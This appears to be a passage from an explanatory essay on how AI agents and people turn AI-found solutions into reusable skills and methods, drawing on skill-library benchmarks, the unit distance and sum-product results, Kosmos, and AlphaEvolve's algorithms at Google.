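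*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) found that GPT-4o built a large library but seldom used it, while the newer GPT-5.3-Codex kept a smaller one and used it more often in later tasks. This suggests that stronger models are better at deciding what to keep, a decision people have mostly made themselves.

### Learning from solutions that worked

Agents do better when they write skills after solving tasks. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a product from the company Zep that turns successful, checked attempts into skills. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, a small model practised on one set of games and then played others in new rooms. The skills from practice raised its success rate by 32.6 percentage points and cut its failures by 57 percent.

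That is a big gain from self-made skills, but the new games involved the same kinds of chores. On a set of business tasks, skills helped much less when the original agent had failed the task and the skills came from related tasks instead of a solution to the task itself. In those cases, they added only 2.0 to 5.6 points.

Other experiments suggest that skills can transfer more widely when agents can choose or revise them. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), robot agents that already had a skill for their task could choose extra ones from other tasks. This raised first-attempt success by 5 to 12.5 points for three of the four agents. In *SkillRevise* (2026), GPT-5.5 revised skills after seeing how its attempts went, and the revised skills also helped four other models on the same tasks. Each of those models did better still with skills revised from its own attempts.

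Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, tested most directly whether improvements carry over to new tasks. They used six benchmarks to test methods that write a skill and, in most cases, keep rewriting it after practice. Of the 36 final skills, 21 improved results on the practice tasks. Only 5 of those 21 kept the full improvement on new tasks of the same kind, while 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none.

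The skills that carried over badly often contained rules that were too specific or too general. One skill told the agent to create a summary file when the task required one. A later edit told it to always create one, which raised the score on practice tasks by 5 points and lowered it on new tasks by 5. A language model that scored each finished skill separately ranked the skills in mostly the same order as their results on new tasks, but it predicted the effect of a single edit poorly. Agents therefore have to test each change on tasks they did not practise on, and this careful testing is part of engineering skill.

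Piao and colleagues' method keeps only a general guide on how to write skills, and uses it to write a new skill for every task. It beat the best existing method on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points. Unlike the others, their agent could also check its work and try again once, so some of the advantage may have come from the second attempt.

### From unit distances to sums and products

None of these experiments involves turning a real discovery into a method that others use. The construction that disproved the unit distance conjecture is a good case to follow because mathematicians began working on it immediately. Will Sawin started by improving the result from OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, raising the exponent of n to 1.014.

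The power in Alon and colleagues' worked example barely exceeds 1. With that power, and leaving constants aside, doubling the number of pairs per point would take a number of points with about 5 × 10^36 digits. With Sawin's power, it would take about 3 × 10^21 points. Sawin's result is an enormous improvement, but it still answers the original question, so it does not count as transfer.

Erdős also asked how many different results you get when you add or multiply all the pairs of numbers in a set. The numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums but 42 different products. The first ten powers of 2, from 1 to 512, have 55 different sums but only 19 different products. The sum-product conjecture says that as a set gets larger, at least one of the two counts must grow nearly as fast as the square of the set's size.

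A seminar notice from the Rényi Institute (2026) reports that Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov have disproved this for real numbers, using tools from algebraic number theory. In his post "Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields", Bloom relates the result to the unit distance problem.

This is the clearest example of an AI result leading to progress on an independent problem. But two of the four mathematicians, Bloom and Sawin, had helped simplify and explain the AI's proof, so they knew it unusually well. The transfer depended on deep knowledge of number theory, and there is no sign that it needed much engineering.

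People had been reusing the technique for decades, including in work on error-correcting codes and sphere packing, before OpenAI's model applied it to another problem. The model's success gave them a reason to try it again.

### A method for one dataset

Kosmos, which alternates between searching the literature and analysing data, devised a way to work out the order of the molecular changes that accompany the build-up of tau, a protein that forms tangles in neurons. It used measurements of proteins in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease.

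A method like this could be useful for many diseases in which scientists can examine tissue only once, after death. So far, though, the evidence for it comes only from the dataset Kosmos devised it for. A method can happen to suit one dataset, just as a practised skill can happen to suit one set of spreadsheets.

To make it reusable, somebody would have to publish code that accepts other data, then run that code unchanged on a second group of patients. They could also test it on simulated data in which they had set the order of events. The coding is fairly routine. Deciding whether the answer is right is harder, because no tool can check the order of events in a diseased brain the way Lean checks a proof. A researcher would need to compare the result with findings from other studies, which takes literature synthesis as well as engineering.

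### Algorithms that Google uses every day

AlphaEvolve's algorithms have had the most practical use. Novikov and colleagues report that one of them helps assign jobs to computers in Google's data centres. When a computer runs out of memory, it can't take on more jobs, even if its processors are idle. The algorithm is a short rule for avoiding this, and it recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

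Another algorithm determines how to divide up large matrix multiplications when Google trains its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve developed the algorithm on half of a collection of realistic matrix sizes, and the researchers tested it on the other half. It made the multiplications 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

These rules work on cases that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and at Google's scale they save a great deal of money. But the new cases are just more jobs for the same data centres and more sizes of matrix, so each rule is reused within one kind of task. Google's engineers supplied the simulator and the other tests, chose which rules to adopt and put them into service. The work took a lot of engineering and apparently little literature synthesis.

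AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications is easier to reuse because of a trick mathematicians have known since the 1960s. The method still works when each of the 16 entries is itself a matrix, so a computer can apply it repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six rounds take 48^6, or 12.2 billion, multiplications. That is 12 percent fewer than the 49^6, or 13.8 billion, that the previous method took, but it may not make a program faster because the new method also needs extra additions.

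The original version, which AlphaEvolve found by search, used complex numbers even when the matrices contained only real ones. Within weeks, the mathematicians Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic used the symmetries of the problem to turn it into a more general method. Their version needs only fractions and works in any number system in which you can divide by 2.

### Curation or the combination of abilities

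People have therefore done most of the work of turning AI solutions into methods others can use. Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues applied number fields to the sum-product problem, Dumas and colleagues removed the complex numbers, and Google's engineers decided which of AlphaEvolve's rules to trust. Evidence from SkillsBench is consistent with this, since agents gained a lot from skills that people had curated and nothing from skills the agents wrote themselves without experience.

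Curating solutions for reuse means choosing what to keep, saying where it applies and testing it somewhere new. The people who did this for the mathematical results relied heavily on knowledge of the literature, while Google's engineers relied on building and testing. An agent with both abilities might do this work without a human, and the compact library that GPT-5.3-Codex kept is an early sign of progress.

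Agents can already adapt a solution once they know which one to use. The agents behind the RSA record, for example, rewrote existing factoring software for graphics processors. Agents have more trouble reliably noticing unexpected connections, as Gick and Holyoak's students did, but OpenAI's model made one when it applied number fields to a problem about points on a plane.

The evidence therefore suggests that human curation explains most reuse so far, but it does not show that literature synthesis and engineering skill together would be insufficient. A fair test would start with problems that an agent has actually solved. A person and the agent would each turn the solutions into a library, using the same amount of time and computing power, and fresh agents would use both libraries on problems from another field. Removing literature search from some of these agents and code execution from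 others would show which ability the transfer depended on.
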